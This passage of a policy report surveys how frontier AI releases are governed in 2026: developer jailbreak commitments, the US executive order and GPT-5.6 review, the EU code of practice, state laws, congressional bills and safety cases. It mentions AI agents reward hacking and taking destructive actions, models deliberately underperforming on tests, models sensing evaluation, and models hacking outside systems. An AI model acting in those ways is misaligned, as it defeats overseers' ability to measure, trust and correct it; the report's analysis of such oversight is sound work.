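Developers' commitments mostly concern jailbreaks and new versions. Anthropic promised in June to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share the replacement safeguards so that others can test them independently. It is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are. Under OpenAI's and Meta's safety frameworks, the duty to reassess a model depends on the company noticing a change, whereas Anthropic's risk reports follow a schedule.

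### Forecasts and real use

The most direct way to check a behaviour test is to compare its forecast with what the model later does in real work. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a recent model. OpenAI has much of what it would need. Its simulation of 54,218 employee tasks predicted 34 serious violations by Astra, and it monitors its staff's coding agents. It could apply the same labels to an equal number of real tasks. If the simulation was accurate, the real count should fall between about 20 and 52. A count outside that range would be hard to explain by chance, and would suggest that the simulation was unrealistic or that employees had started giving the model different work. The comparison would still miss any violation the monitor can't recognise, because both counts depend on the monitor.

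Public complaints can't replace this comparison. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and the number of tasks that went well is unknown, so they can't give a failure rate. They are more useful for finding gaps in the tests. In the collection, 17.2% of the reports are labeled as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures. The difference must be partly because people notice a deleted folder much sooner than a faked result.

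## Government powers and proposed standards

Developers made most of the release decisions described so far under rules they had written themselves. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, because no American law gave officials the job of approving AI models. The European Union and three American states have passed rules, some of them before that order, and members of Congress have proposed others. These rules and proposals differ mainly in how much they let developers decide.

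### Four kinds of rule

A government can require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it. It can require the company to assess a model's risks before release and decide whether they are acceptable. It can have outsiders test the model or check the company's controls. Or it can forbid release until an official gives permission. Under the first three approaches, the company can release the model unless someone steps in to stop it.

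The table places each rule or proposal by its main requirement, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Main requirement | Status | Could officials stop a release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a policy and follow it | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a policy and follow it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
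| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a policy and follow it, with yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess risk before release | In force; the code is voluntary | Yes, usually after launch |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Outside testing | Voluntary | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Outside checks on controls | Voluntary | No |
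| FRONTIER Act | Outside testing | Bill | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside testing | Discussion draft | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposals | Outside testing | Proposal | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Permission | Bill | Yes |

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmarks counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get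 the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which can be much earlier than public release. Press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. If the order had existed when Anthropic was preparing Claude Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model from about 8 March, a month before the partners got it and three months before the public got Fable 5.

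The industry's main gain was the shortening of this window to 30 days. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that allowed 90 days, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey called the cut to 30 days a minor win and said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

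The order expressly bars its use to create a licence or "preclearance" requirement. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order voluntary in form but thought it created a significant system for reviewing models before release.

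### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

Events later that month supported the lawyers' reading. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the time being. The Trump administration had asked for the restriction and approved the roughly 20 partners, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports, citing *The Information*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

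OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". It said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, though it also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Officials were approving customers before the government had finished setting up its voluntary framework. Their request also came two weeks after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business, even though the order describes participation as voluntary.

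By 8 July, the Commerce Department had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reports that CAISI, the department's testing centre, had run more tests and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The limited release lasted only about 12 days. The government did not publish the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the model restricted.

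The White House said in early August that its framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping the hacking benchmarks secret is defensible, since a published test could help attackers or leak into training data. Those risks do not justify secrecy about deadlines, the choice of partners or a company's options if it disagrees.

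At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told more than ten companies that the government would not, for now, test open-weight models under the framework, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). This exempts the one form of release that a developer can't reverse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its criteria. No single department was in charge, and the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce shared the lead.

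### The testing centre and the September accord

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a new name. On 29 September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the preferred term is now "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre's NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

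It still tests models by agreement. It is the industry's main contact in the government and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, before the change of name, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Access to these versions is useful for measuring capability. But the centre must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is awkward because its own findings could justify restrictions at home.

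On the day of the naming order, Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed an accord on safety. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
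2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

These layers resemble the governance measures, such as internal audit, on which SaferAI's graders had found developers weakest. A company that adopted all four would improve on most of the policies those graders saw. However, the accord sets no pass mark and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

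### The European Union's code of practice

European law comes closest to requiring a formal decision before release. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must show by other means that they meet the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

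Under that chapter, a company defines tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would find acceptable. It then tests the model and compares the results with the tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.

The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that work less well than expected, and changes after release. For example, if a company decides that a score of 60 on some test would mean unacceptable risk, and expects users to find ways of adding 10 points within a year, it should treat 50 as the limit. The 10 is a guess, and the code doesn't supply the scientific basis that Anthropic found lacking when it dropped its own fixed margin.

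The company must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version. The company does not have to wait for the office's approval before launching the model.

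Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do this work.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, it will mostly learn about a model's risks from a report the company provides just after launching it.

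### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it will miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it. Developers that meet both conditions must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

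The framework has to explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively internally, though Kwon and Casper found gaps in this requirement.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general enforce the promises a developer makes in its own framework. A developer that launches a model its framework forbids breaks the law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework, and may weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small for a large company. Under the European formula, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million.

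Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires published frameworks and covers internal use, and it has a similar revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

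Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could discover that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, which readers could not learn from the company's framework. However, an annual audit may come months after a model's release.

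Federal lawmakers could override all three. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan discussion draft from early June would have temporarily displaced certain state AI laws.

### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each of the three main federal proposals of late 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

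Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could still block a model. A developer might therefore have to guess which test results would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators at developers' premises, where they could see models that never go on sale. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, presumably including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI took less than five months in 2026 to go from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2.

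Anthropic's proposals are closest to this draft. According to 高, the company supports compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous deployments, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed risk assessments at the start of each frontier training run and at the start of internal use, as well as evaluators based inside companies. Those checks would come at the stages where the incidents of 2026 began. Large developers can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in supporting them, whatever its other reasons.

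Its competitors favour other policies. OpenAI wants a single national standard in place of differing state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggests getting several states to pass similar laws first and then asking Congress to adopt the result. Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly argued against early restrictions on open models. Trump, who would normally have to sign any bill, has said that AI companies should police themselves.

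### Technical standards

A law can require a company to assess risk without explaining what a good assessment looks like, and several organisations have tried to supply that detail. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers the choice between quick tests and more realistic ones. The forum represents AI developers, so its advice is practical, but it has little reason to recommend a standard that its members would fail. METR offers an example framework that companies can adapt into their own policies. A shared template would make those policies easier to compare, although no company has to use it.

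NIST is also seeking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. Shared methods would make trials easier to compare, even if the guide stayed voluntary.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim. A table of scores is harder to review because it leaves out the reasoning that connects the scores to the developer's decision.

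*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for its safety. The first argument is the easiest to test and the first to stop working as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about Astra's hacking ability and had to rely on safeguards instead.

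OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology shows what the method would expose. Written as a safety case, the finding would need at least these five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| A model needs the skills in the four design tests to reach Critical | Plausible, but the tests cover one of five obstacles |
| Astra scored below the pass marks | Strong |
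| The marks are in the right place | Mostly expert opinion, and OpenAI calls them preliminary |
| Testers brought out Astra's full ability | OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound |
| Astra did not deliberately underperform | OpenAI would probably be unable to detect this reliably |

If the conclusion depends on every claim, small doubts about each one add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 77% sure that all of them are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 99% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99.8% sure of each, and AI developers can rarely justify that much confidence. If any claim were false, Astra might still be below Critical for some other reason, but the argument would no longer establish that it is.

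It is still unclear how confident a developer should be in a safety case before proceeding, and how to measure that confidence when most of the evidence is expert judgement. Reviewers also have no dependable way to find claims that a safety case omits. A safety case for a bridge can last for years, but a new tool or a better prompting method can invalidate one for an AI model within weeks, so developers need to know which changes should make them revisit it. Safety cases also need reviewers who have the expertise and no stake in the launch. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's own governance body reviews them.

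The last problem has occurred outside AI. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that competent work would have found the danger. AI companies are under more pressure than that team to reach a favourable conclusion, because a launch depends on it.

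### Should a release need official permission?

Supporters of mandatory approval point to a conflict of interest, since the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also gain from selling it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under current arrangements, outside evaluators can't stop a launch.

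Competition makes this worse, even for well-intentioned executives, and Anthropic cited it when giving up its promise to pause. A legal requirement on every developer in the market would remove much of that pressure. This is probably the best argument for requiring approval, because it relies on a leading developer's account of its own incentives and does not assume that executives are reckless.

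Opponents answer that approval takes time. Testers have estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and a 30-day review is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The delay hurts defenders as well as the company if the developer can't do other useful work during the review. An approval process with no deadline could do far more harm. But developers already spend weeks testing a model, and officials could do much of their work during that time.

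The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war, according to ABC News, and some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei for the need for government scrutiny. The administration then acted against Fable 5 on evidence that almost nobody in the security industry found convincing, according to the security expert Alex Stamos. This doesn't prove retaliation, but an official who can withhold permission without giving reasons can punish a critic by delaying, and a company that expects this may avoid criticizing the government.

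Today's tests would also be a weak basis for a licence. UK AISI has said that the science is too immature for evaluators to certify a model as safe, and a regulator would face the same saturated benchmarks and models that suspect they are being tested. Its approval could therefore reassure the public more than the evidence justified. Weak tests also make rigid rules riskier. Anthropic could rewrite its original thresholds when they stopped working, while a legislature might take years to do the same. Companies use these tests too, so their weakness is not a reason to trust companies more.

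The last objection is that an American rule binds only companies under US jurisdiction. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 without seeking US government approval, and Stamos argued that hobbling American models was "about the dumbest thing" a government could do if it wanted to beat China. This objection has some force for abilities that foreign open models already have, but much less for those that only the leading closed models have, which a regulator would most want to examine.

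How serious these problems are depends partly on whether the regulator must approve each release or only has the power to block one. If approval is required, a slow, understaffed or hostile regulator stops a release by doing nothing. A regulator with only a blocking power has to act, and the law can require it to give reasons that a court can review. But a dangerous model may then be released because an overworked official missed it, and for open weights that mistake would be permanent. It would be reasonable to require approval for publishing the weights of the most capable models and rely on a blocking power for hosted ones, which a developer can still withdraw.

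The GPT-5.6 case suggests that the government can be involved in release decisions even without a licensing law. In practice, OpenAI needed the administration's agreement for each customer, under unpublished criteria. A statute with stated grounds, a deadline and a right of appeal would give officials more formal power than the June order does, but it could give them less discretion in using it.
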